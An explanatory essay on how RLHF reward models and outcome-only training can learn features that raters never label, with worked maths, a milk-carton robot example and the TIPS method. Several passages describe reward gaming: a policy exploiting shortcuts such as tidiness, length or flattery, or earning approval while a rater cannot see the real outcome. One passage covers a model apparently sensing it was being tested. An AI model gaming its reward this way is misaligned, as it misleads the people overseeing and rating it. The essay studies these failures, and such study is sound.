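# Whether human feedback and reinforcement learning can teach a model structure it never observes directly

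## What is hidden, from whom, and what the ratings say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to score higher. For many tasks nobody can write such a formula, but people can still pick the better of two attempts, and RLHF turns those choices into a score. By 2023 it had become the main way to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before release. Human choices remain in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers for "preference selection".

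Raters give little explanation for their choices. A rater may prefer answer B because answer A contains a false date, yet the training data record only that B won. Can a model trained on such data still come to represent the false date, or whatever else the rater based the choice on? A *latent feature* is a property like this, which affects how good a behaviour is but which the model never receives as a separate input or as a label. The *approval signal* is the rating, comparison, or thumbs up or down, which indicates how good a behaviour was but not why.

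### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF begins with a *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning starts. For a chatbot, this is usually a network that has already learned to produce text by training on many web pages. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps. Developers first sample behaviours from the base model and collect people's feedback on them. They then fit a second network, the *reward model*, to predict that feedback. Finally, they train the *policy*, the model whose behaviour they want to change, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for differing too much from the base model. In practice, they repeat these steps several times.

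Researchers use a reward model because human time is scarce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that popularised the modern method. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. They could also declare a tie or decline to compare. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model's predictions replaced human judgment for the rest.

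To get from choices to scores, the method borrows a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If behaviours A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance that a rater prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%, whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. The gap between two players' chess ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other. A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it.

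Training fits the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen option 2 points above the other and about 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below, and training makes a much larger correction in the second case. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

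Neither the formula nor the loss includes the reasons for the human's judgments. Christiano and colleagues describe the fitted reward, a single number, as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". The network that produces this number must compute any features behind the judgments internally. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design for language as a full language model with one small layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into a score. Such a network has ample capacity for a representation of false dates, but the loss requires only that the differences between scores be correct.

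The ratings carry little information in other ways too. Lambert notes that some developers have collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer was preferred. Preferences are also relative, so a wrong answer can be preferred if the other one is worse.

### Three ways for a feature to go unobserved

"Never observed directly" can mean that nobody labelled the feature, that the model's input lacks it, or that the rater cannot see it, and these are very different obstacles. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use the example of a household robot that has to learn its new owners' preferences. Suppose a similar robot tidies the kitchen after dinner, and its owner compares recordings of two evenings and picks one. Among other things, she cares whether the milk has been out of the fridge for too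 long, which is the latent feature here.

In the first case, the robot's camera has the carton in view all evening and its log records the time, so the robot's input contains everything needed to work out whether the milk was left out. The owner watches the same recordings and prefers the evening when the milk went back promptly. She never tags a recording "milk left out", so the feature is computable but unlabelled. Her choices still depend on it, which gives training at least some signal to learn from.

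Suppose the robot switches on at nine. On some evenings the milk has been out since six, and on others somebody put it down a minute ago. The owner knows which, but the robot sees the same carton on the counter either way, so the feature is missing from the model's input. The owner may therefore give identical inputs opposite ratings, and a network that gives each input one score cannot match both. If the milk is sour on three such evenings in ten, the most the network can learn is that the milk has a 30% chance of being sour. More ratings would not help, but giving the robot a thermometer might.

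In the remaining case, the robot has watched the carton all evening, but the owner sees only a photograph of a clean counter and a closed fridge, so the state of the milk is hidden from her. Her approval no longer carries any information about the milk, and a robot can earn full marks by putting sour milk away neatly. Casper and colleagues make the general point that, in such cases, what the human was shown does not determine whether the behaviour is desirable.

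A situation in which the rater or the model sees only part of what matters is usually called *partial observability*. It matters a great deal which of them lacks information, because missing input limits what the model can compute, whereas a rater's incomplete view limits what the model can learn from the ratings.

A feature can move from one case to another as time passes. A picture of the carton at ten o'clock looks the same whether the carton has been on the counter for five minutes or three hours. The time it has spent there is a *hidden state*, meaning information about the past that affects the present reward but cannot be determined from the present observation. A *memoryless reward model*, which scores each moment from the present state and action alone, cannot use this information, even if the full recording shows it. Christiano and colleagues used reward models with little or no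 memory (in Atari, the last four observations) and noted that a partially observable task might need a reward that depends on the whole sequence.

### What "the model learned it" can mean

Claims that a model has learned a feature vary in strength. The weakest is about behaviour, for example that the robot gets the milk back into the fridge in time. A stronger claim is that the network's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes when choosing an action, encode how long the milk has been out. Researchers often test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. Another claim is that the robot can report the feature, answering correctly when its owner asks whether the milk is still good.

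A model can behave well without encoding the hidden feature, or encode it without ever using it. If the milk always stands on the left, a robot that clears the counter from left to right will put the milk away first without tracking how long it has been out. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of encoding until the robot has been tested with the milk somewhere else.

Language models can also encode something without reporting it. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a transcript in which the opening of the model's reply had already been written for it, as if it were reading out a manual for a break-in. The model continued briefly, then stopped and declined. It never mentioned a test in its text, but a tool that translates activations into short phrases returned "you may be testing whether I'll produce this". Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate,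 that its output shows an association without establishing that the model reasoned with it, and that the example cannot show whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal. The case concerns how to interpret a trained model and is not evidence that approval taught it anything.

In the 2017 experiments, agents learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, without ever seeing the true reward. In the simulated robotics tasks, that reward was built from distances, positions and velocities, so the hidden quantity was computable but unlabelled. The results show that the agents learned behaviour that serves the reward. They leave open what the agents' networks encoded, because the researchers measured how well the agents performed.

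### Outcomes, steps and answer checks

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence under judgment: the robot's evening, a game, or a chain of written reasoning. An *outcome label* is one verdict on all of it, and a *step label* is a verdict on a single step. For reasoning tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the outcome reward as 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum of scores,

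$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ scores step $t$ in the light of the steps before it.

Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77. A solution that wrongly counts 9 as a prime, then leaves it out of the addition, also reaches 77 and gets 1. Labels on each step would catch both errors. Human annotators typically mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, which narrows the search for what went wrong. But an "incorrect" label on the list of primes doesn't include the reason, which is that 9 is divisible by 3. Without step labels, the training process has to determine which earlier steps caused a later verdict. This problem is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the trajectory gets longer.

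The check on 77 also differs from human approval because it compares an answer with a known fact and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. An explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, has no such check. Somebody must judge whether it is clear, complete and helpful, and a reward model must learn to imitate those judgments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque.

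Developers also use signals that fall between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, where a language model judges an answer against explicit criteria and the training system combines the results into one score. A criterion such as "the milk goes back within half an hour" would help the judge, but the policy might still receive only the total. Researchers also simulate raters. In addition to human contractors, Christiano and colleagues used a program that looked up the true reward of both clips and chose the clip with the higher reward. Such a program can test whether a method recovers a known reward from comparisons alone. It does not show that people's approval has the same regularity, and neither does a game score or a check on an answer.

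### Two expectations

One reason to expect a model to learn latent features is that the feedback depends on them. If the owner's choices depend on whether the milk is fresh, a reward model that doesn't track freshness will mispredict some of them and have a higher loss. A policy trained on the scores of a reward model that does track it will then do better if it can tell fresh milk from sour whenever the right action differs. On this view, nobody needs to label the feature, because the owner's choices already reflect it. Lambert takes a similar view of reward models in general, writing that they "compress complex features in the data into a representation" for later training.

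But the loss rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them. Suppose that in 95 of 100 comparisons, the evening with the fresher milk is also the evening with the tidier counter. A reward model that uses only the counter's tidiness predicts 95 of the owner's choices. The other five look much like rater error, since we would expect about five wrong choices from the 10% allowance for random answers. Tidiness is a *shortcut*, an easier feature that goes along with approval in the training data but is not what the rater cares about. A policy trained on this reward model can earn a high reward by wiping the counter, even if the milk is not fresh. Real preference data contain many possible shortcuts, and Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer.

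Both arguments can be right about different data. Much depends on how often, if ever, the comparisons include evenings when the outcomes for the milk and the counter differ. Much also depends on *coverage*, which is how well the behaviours tried in training include the ones a good policy would need. If the robot never puts the milk away before wiping the counter, the owner can't express a preference for evenings when it does.

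## How approval can shape a feature that nobody labelled

The robot's owner never labels the milk, so a reward model can learn about it only from its mistakes in predicting her choices. Neural networks learn by *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each internal quantity contributed to an error and adjusts the network to reduce the error. A preference between two evenings can therefore change the network's internal quantities, even though the preference concerns only the final scores.

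### From a wrong prediction to a hidden unit

A *hidden unit* is one of the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In the design that Lambert describes, the score is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If $h_k$ is the activity of unit $k$ and $u_k$ is its weight, then

$$r = \sum_k u_k h_k$$

Take one comparison, and let $+$ mark the behaviour the rater chose and $-$ the one she rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss is $\ell = -\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its derivatives are

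$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k} = -\varepsilon\,(h_k^+ - h_k^-), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k^+} = -\varepsilon\,u_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k^-} = +\varepsilon\,u_k$$

with $\varepsilon = 1 - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$. This $\varepsilon$ is the error on the comparison, the probability that the model gave to the option the rater rejected. It is 0.12 if the model had the chosen option 2 points ahead, 0.5 if it had them level, and 0.88 if it had the chosen option 2 points behind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, calls this "implicit hard-example mining", because comparisons that the model already predicts with confidence hardly change it. The survey adds that the updates are largest when the two scores are close. That is true only of pairs the model already ranks correctly, since confident mistakes produce larger updates still.

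Training moves each quantity against its derivative. The weight $u_k$ therefore rises if unit $k$ was more active for the chosen behaviour, falls if it was more active for the rejected one, and stays put if the two were equal. If $u_k$ is positive, training also pushes the unit to be more active on the chosen behaviour and less active on the rejected one. The unit can only change its activity through the weights in the layers beneath it, so the chain rule passes the push down to them. For any such weight $\theta$,

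$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = -\varepsilon \sum_k u_k \left(\frac{\partial h_k^+}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial h_k^-}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

These formulas contain no label for any unit. A feature unrelated to the rater's choices will appear in the preferred option about as often as in the rejected one, so its updates tend to cancel over many comparisons. If her choices depend on a feature, its updates mostly point in the same direction and add up.

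One comparison also changes the scores of behaviours that nobody compared. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked this out for the simple case in which the hidden units stay fixed and only the output weights learn. With a step of size $\eta$, the score of a new behaviour changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\varepsilon \sum_k h_k^{\text{new}}\,(h_k^+ - h_k^-)$$

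A behaviour's reward rises if its activations are more like those of the chosen behaviour than those of the rejected one, and falls if the reverse is true. To test this, the researchers wrote four replies agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and always marked agreement as preferred, without involving a rater. They trained the whole network, including the hidden units. The reward models ranked paraphrases of the replies perfectly, although the paraphrases used different words. When the researchers instead computed the reward from the probabilities that a language model gave to the words of a reply, accuracy on the paraphrases was about 2%. So the same comparisons can strengthen a feature of meaning or a feature of wording, depending on how the network produces the reward.

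These networks had already learned from a great deal of text, and probably distinguished agreement from disagreement before training on human comparisons began. That training may only have had to increase the effect of this distinction on their outputs.

### Two bits and four comparisons

Reweighting existing features isn't enough if no visible feature predicts approval by itself. Suppose the robot's input contains two bits. Bit $a$ is 1 if the milk carton is empty, and bit $b$ is 1 if it ends the evening in the fridge. The owner wants full cartons in the fridge and empty ones out of it, so she approves exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, but the input has no separate bit for whether the carton is where it belongs.

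Two approved behaviours and two rejected ones form four approved-rejected pairs. A reward ranks a pair correctly if the approved behaviour scores higher. One possible reward is linear in the visible bits, $r = w_a a + w_b b$, with neither weight zero. Another is $r = v d$, where $v$ is positive and the hidden unit $d$ is 1 when $a$ differs from $b$ and 0 otherwise.

| Approved $(a,b)$ | Rejected $(a,b)$ | Gap, linear reward | Gap, reward using $d$ |
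|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, out of fridge (1,0) | Full, out of fridge (0,0) | $w_a$ | $v$ |
| Full, in fridge (0,1) | Empty, in fridge (1,1) | $-w_a$ | $v$ |
| Full, in fridge (0,1) | Full, out of fridge (0,0) | $w_b$ | $v$ |
| Empty, out of fridge (1,0) | Empty, in fridge (1,1) | $-w_b$ | $v$ |

Whatever sign $w_a$ has, the linear reward gets exactly one of the top two rows right, and the same is true of $w_b$ and the bottom two. It therefore ranks two of the four pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. If the four pairs are equally common, more data does not help, because the loss is lowest, at 0.69 per comparison, when both weights are zero and the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance. The reward that uses $d$ ranks all four pairs correctly, and with $v = 2$ its loss is 0.13.

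A network might arrive at $d$ from random weights in the following way. Suppose one unit happens to compute $\max(0,\ 0.3a - 0.2b)$ and has an output weight of zero. Its activity is 0.3 for an empty carton out of the fridge, 0.1 for an empty carton in the fridge, and 0 for a full carton in either place. Its average activity is 0.15 for approved behaviours and 0.05 for rejected ones, so training raises its output weight. Once the output weight is positive, training also changes the incoming weights. The only rejected behaviour that activates the unit is the empty carton in the fridge, and training reduces that activity by making the weight on $b$ more negative. At this stage, the changes to the weight on $a$ cancel out. Once the weight on $b$ falls below $-0.3$, the unit responds only to empty cartons out of the fridge, and its weight on $a$ starts to grow.

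A unit that starts with the weights the other way round becomes a detector for "full and in the fridge" in the same way, and the sum of the two units is the feature $d$. Many units don't get a useful training signal from the first comparisons. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,\ 0.2a + 0.3b)$ has an average activity of 0.25 on both approved and rejected behaviours, so these comparisons cause no net change in its output weight.

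Researchers have proved versions of this account for larger networks. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) studied data in four clusters arranged like the four cartons, with opposite clusters sharing a label. A formula produced the labels, and an adversary could then corrupt a small constant fraction of them. Linear classifiers do no better than guessing on these data. At first, most of the network's hidden units correlated only weakly with any cluster, but gradient descent, the standard training method, amplified these correlations until nearly every unit responded strongly to one cluster. The trained network's error rate was close to the share of corrupted labels, so it had learned the rule despite the noise. This matters for human feedback because raters also make mistakes. The network did not need a single unit for "differs", because it could compute the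 distinction by adding up the outputs of units that responded to separate clusters.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, placed the two relevant bits among $d$ visible ones (here $d$ is a count, not the unit above). Ordinary training learned the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, whereas methods that keep a network close to its starting features need about $d^2$. In the proof, a small share of units first picks up the signal while the others drift. The output weights of the units that picked up the signal then grow, so their incoming weights learn faster, which makes the output weights grow further.

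Both proofs use a label on each example, whereas RLHF uses comparisons. But the loss has the same logistic form, so the mechanism should carry over if the comparisons include all four kinds of pair. Learning takes many more examples when approval depends on more bits at once. Glasgow cites a conjecture that the number of examples grows roughly as $d^{L-1}$ for $L$ of 2 or more, where $d$ is the number of visible bits and $L$ measures how many of them the network must combine before it gets any benefit. For $d = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100 examples when $L = 2$ and a million when $L = 4$.

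### What reaches the policy

So far only the reward model has learned anything. When the policy trains on the learned scores, a typical update follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the learned score of behaviour $y$, $\bar r$ is an average score, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces $y$. The reward model's hidden units don't appear here. If it has a unit for "the carton is where it belongs", the policy receives only the score that the unit helped to produce, and has to develop whatever features it needs by trial and error.

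Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that separating reward learning from policy training lets developers train the policy on episodes that nobody has rated and test the reward model by itself. But the separation also means that a feature can be lost between the human feedback and the policy.

The policy may not need the feature. A robot that can see whether a carton is empty needs only to put full cartons in the fridge and take empty ones out, without judging whether a carton is in the right place. If every carton in training is full, the robot can earn the top score by always putting the carton in the fridge, and doesn't need to check whether it is empty.

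The reward model may also be wrong about behaviours that appear only once the policy starts to improve. Christiano and colleagues tested this in Atari games with their simulated rater. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Feedback collected throughout training worked better, because the comparisons then covered what the agent had begun to do.

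Finally, a network may be able to recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Razin and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of routes through a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the other was not. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but when asked to write a Hamiltonian cycle, it never produced a correct one, even for graphs in its training set. The same network did the scoring and the writing, so the failure did not come from passing a score from one model to another. The researchers also proved that such a model can rank answers correctly while its chance of writing a correct one rises by no more than a constant factor. A chance that starts close to zero can therefore stay close to zero, and reinforcement learning cannot reward correct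 answers that the model never writes.

### The backflip

In the best-known demonstration that preferences can define a goal, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. Hopper has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and moves by applying force at three joints. The researchers compared pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, choosing the one closer to a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. After training, the robot could consistently flip, land upright and flip again.

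The researchers also removed other sources of information about the task. Hopper episodes normally end when the robot falls over, which would have been a clue that falling was bad. They made all episodes the same length, so the human's choices were the only guidance about what to do.

The reward model was small, with two layers of 64 hidden units, and had no memory, so it scored each moment of a clip separately and added up the scores. But a backflip happens over time, and a still photograph of an upside-down robot doesn't show whether it is halfway through a flip or falling on its head.

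The robot's state at a single moment includes information about its motion, which a photograph would not. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a current version of the simulated robot, lists five positions or angles and six velocities, including the speed at which the torso rotates. Adding up that speed over a clip gives the total angle turned, so a score that rises with the speed of backward rotation will favour clips in which the robot completes more of a flip, even though the reward model sees only one moment at a time.

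OpenAI published a hand-written reward that works in this way. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height, joint movement and backward drift, all measured at the present moment. It took two hours to write and produced a backflip, though a less elegant one than human feedback did.

The experiment is good evidence that people can use comparisons to teach a goal they can recognise but have not defined. Like the other 2017 tasks, it is much weaker evidence about internal features, because the researchers judged only behaviour. The reward model may have formed some representation of take-off, rotation and landing, but the hand-written formula shows that a backflip doesn't require one.

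Some of the Atari results are slightly more relevant. OpenAI released clips of agents trained on human feedback, with a bar showing how much approval the reward model predicted at each moment. It reported that the agents had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, a submarine game. The contractors' instructions did warn against running out of air, but the reward model received only the contractors' choices. The predicted approval may have followed the oxygen supply, or something else that changes when the submarine surfaces to refill it.

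### What comparisons cannot settle

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if the rater can also declare a tie. It carries less if the model can already predict the answer. For example, if the model gives one option an 88% chance and that probability is accurate, the choice carries about half a bit on average. The 900 comparisons used to train the backflip therefore supplied around 900 bits at most. A network of the size that Christiano and colleagues used has about 5,000 adjustable weights if it takes Hopper's eleven state variables and three joint forces as input, so the comparisons could not have fixed even one bit of each weight. The network's design, its random starting point and the training method also helped determine which features it formed.

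More comparisons help only if they include behaviours on which the possible rules disagree. Suppose that nobody ever leaves an empty carton in the fridge. Every rejected behaviour then involves leaving a full carton out of the fridge, and the linear reward $a + b$ ranks every pair correctly. The owner's choices fit both "exactly one of these is true" and "at least one of these is true", however many evenings she compares.

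Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation causes similar trouble. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used a dataset of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on the simulated choices without showing them either score. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the models correctly predicted 69.3% of choices on new answers of the same kind and 64.5% on answers where the features pulled in opposite directions. With a training correlation of 0.9, those figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell by only 1.7 percentage points, so a shortcut can go unnoticed if that is the only test. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63,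 so the problem is realistic.

Some ambiguities would remain even with an unlimited number of comparisons. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that for a chatbot the amount can vary from prompt to prompt. This is harmless when all episodes are equally long, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can matter when a task ends on completion. For example, one reward might give the robot a point for every minute it spends cleaning, while another takes a point away. Both make the same predictions about clips of equal length, but the first would train the robot to dawdle and the second would train it to finish as fast as it could.

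Comparisons of whole trajectories also do not determine how the reward is spread over the steps. If the robot gets 5 extra points whenever it opens the fridge and loses 5 whenever it closes it, the total stays the same for every evening that begins and ends with the fridge closed. The owner's choices between such evenings therefore cannot show whether these points exist. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories always leave this kind of ambiguity. Comparisons of all possible fragments, down to single steps, remove it.

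The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater errs more often when two options are close in value. If she does, the frequency of her errors reveals how much better one option is. Suppose instead that a rater who never errs ranks three evenings as good, middling and bad. Her ranking reveals only their order, so a robot can't tell from it whether to choose a sure middling evening or an even chance of a good or a bad one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that comparisons determine the best policy, though not necessarily the reward function, when the rater sees everything and her errors follow exactly the assumed pattern. Real raters are unlikely to err in exactly this way, so the guarantee is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons can provide.

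These results all concern a reward model's scores. Its internal features are even less certain, because different features can produce the same scores. One network could score the milk cartons by adding a unit for "empty and out of the fridge" to a unit for "full and in the fridge". Another could compute $a + b$ and subtract twice the output of a unit for "empty and in the fridge". Both networks give 1 to each approved behaviour and 0 to each rejected one, so no comparison between behaviours can favour either network.

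Inspecting a network's internals doesn't necessarily reveal how it represents a feature. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the "differs" rule itself, using correct answers rather than preferences. They searched it exhaustively for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent ways to interpret the units in each. Larger networks allowed more interpretations. The number fell when the researchers trained one network on several logical rules at once, up to about four. Approval that depends on the same feature in several tasks might likewise limit the ways a reward model can represent that feature, although the experiment did not test preferences.

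## What correct verdicts force a model to represent

It is hard to tell from a network's activations how it represents a feature. But a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering produces text that people can read and grade. Researchers can therefore reward a model only for its final verdict, then check whether its reasoning has become more accurate about things the reward did not measure.

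*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called TIPS to train language models to judge solutions to maths problems. The latent feature is whether each step of a solution is correct. A model can work this out from the text, but it gets no step labels in training. Its only training label is whether the final answer is right, not whether anyone approved of it.

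### One reward for the whole response

TIPS gives the model a problem and a candidate solution divided into numbered paragraphs. The model writes its reasoning, labels each paragraph 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and then labels the answer 1 or 0. The reward is 1 if this last label is correct and 0 otherwise.

In one example, the problem is to find 0 raised to a very large positive power. The solution gives the answer as 1 by misapplying the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. Here 0 is the base, not the exponent, so the answer is 0. Even before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, identified the mix-up in its written reasoning and marked the paragraph as invalid. A model will usually reject the answer if it detects such a mistake and probably accept it otherwise, so Fan and colleagues expected that rewarding correct verdicts would also strengthen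 the checking that leads to them.

For each solution, the model writes a group of responses, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose five of eight responses reach the right verdict. The average reward is 0.625, so those five each get a score of +0.375 and the other three each get −0.625. Training then makes every word of the five more likely and every word of the three less likely, including the step labels. If a response reaches the right verdict but mislabels the third paragraph, training reinforces the wrong label too. Step labels improve only if accurate checking is more common in responses with correct verdicts than in those with wrong ones.

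The model's instructions ask for step labels and explain what they mean, so the feature is named even though it is unlabelled. The robot's owner, however, never mentions milk. TIPS tests whether verdicts can make a model better at checking something it already knows to look for, which is easier than discovering what matters.

### From the verdict to the steps

Fan and colleagues also argue mathematically that accurate verdicts require information about the steps. Their argument uses *entropy*, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, an event with a 90% chance has 0.469 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

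Let $D$ be the true verdict, $Y$ the true labels of all the steps, and $Z$ the model's written reasoning. Let $R$ be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to write, and let $P_e$ be the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains when $R$ is known. $I(Z;Y \mid R)$ is how much $Z$ further reduces uncertainty about the step labels when $R$ is already known.

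The first theorem concerns the verdict. Anyone who has both $R$ and $Z$ can predict $D$ with an error rate of $P_e$, simply by reading off the model's verdict. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, their remaining uncertainty about $D$ is at most

$$H_b(P_e) = -P_e \log_2 P_e - (1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e)$$

Before they read the reasoning, their uncertainty was $H(D \mid R)$. The reasoning must have supplied at least the difference:

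$$I(Z;D \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e)$$

The second theorem gets from the verdict to the steps. What the reasoning reveals about the verdict may come from what it reveals about the steps, or it may concern something that the steps leave undecided. The latter part can't be larger than $H(D \mid Y,R)$, the uncertainty about the verdict that remains when every step label is known. The rest must be information about the steps:

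$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ \ge\ I(Z;D \mid R) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Together, the theorems give

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The model's information about the steps is at least the difficulty of the verdict, minus a term for the error rate, minus the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the steps are known.

Suppose the verdict starts with 0.9 bits of uncertainty, the model gets 10% of verdicts wrong, and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of that uncertainty. The reasoning must then contain at least $0.9 - 0.469 - 0.1 = 0.331$ bits about the steps. If the model gets 30% wrong, the error term rises from 0.469 to 0.881 bits and the result is −0.081. Information is never negative, so the bound is uninformative. With the other figures unchanged, the bound stops being useful at an error rate of about 24%.

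### Reasoning that contains only the verdict

A model can satisfy the bound without locating the errors. Suppose that half of all solutions are sound and the rest first go wrong at one of four equally likely steps, after which every later step also counts as wrong. Specifying the step labels takes 2 bits on average, and the verdict takes 1. If $R$ gives no clue and the model's verdicts are perfect, the bound requires 1 bit about the steps. Reasoning that consisted only of the word "sound" or "flawed" would provide that bit by revealing whether there is an error, but it would leave all four positions equally likely. Reasoning that also named the first faulty step would provide 2 bits on average and earn the same reward.

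Longer solutions cannot raise the bound above 1 bit, because a two-way verdict has at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

The proof also applies to any judge with the same error rate, including one that never received a reward, so it can't show that reinforcement learning put the information in the model's reasoning. And it doesn't cover the step labels that the model writes afterwards, which could contradict that reasoning.

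Another difficulty is that entropy does not measure how much work it takes to reach a verdict. The statement $7{,}919 \times 7{,}907 = 62{,}615{,}533$ is true and can be checked without further information, but most people would have to do the multiplication. If $R$ preserved the whole text of the problem and solution, $H(D \mid R)$ would be zero, however laborious the checking, and the bound would again be uninformative. Fan and colleagues assume that $R$ leaves the verdict partly open. This is plausible if $R$ is a lossy summary and the model can go back to the text as it writes, but they do not measure how much uncertainty is left. The argument is best read as an explanation of why TIPS might work, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

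### Whether the model finds the errors

The main test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to mark the first wrong step in each solution, and kept a solution only if three of them agreed. TIPS did not train on these human labels. A model must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so it is low if either is low. To score well, a model must locate errors as well as detect them. A judge that always knew whether a solution was flawed, but guessed the error's position among five steps, would get 20% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, for an F1 of only 33.

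Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 3,200 solutions with one verdict each. The "Instruct" version rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and the "Thinking" version, which writes longer reasoning, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Even a model that never flagged a correct solution would have to name the exact faulty step in about 64% of flawed solutions to score 77.7, and in about 74% to score 85.2. Reasoning that contained only a verdict could not produce such scores. The researchers also found gains in several other model families.

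Two earlier methods that learn from verdicts alone did far worse on the same model and data. ImplicitPRM scored 26.7 and AutoPSV scored 28.6, and with 197,000 solutions they reached only 41.5 and 45.3. ImplicitPRM comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It scores a solution by the log of the ratio between the text's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model. This score is a sum over the words, so each step's share can serve as that step's score. But the verdict constrains only the total and, like comparisons of whole trajectories, doesn't determine how the total is divided among the steps.

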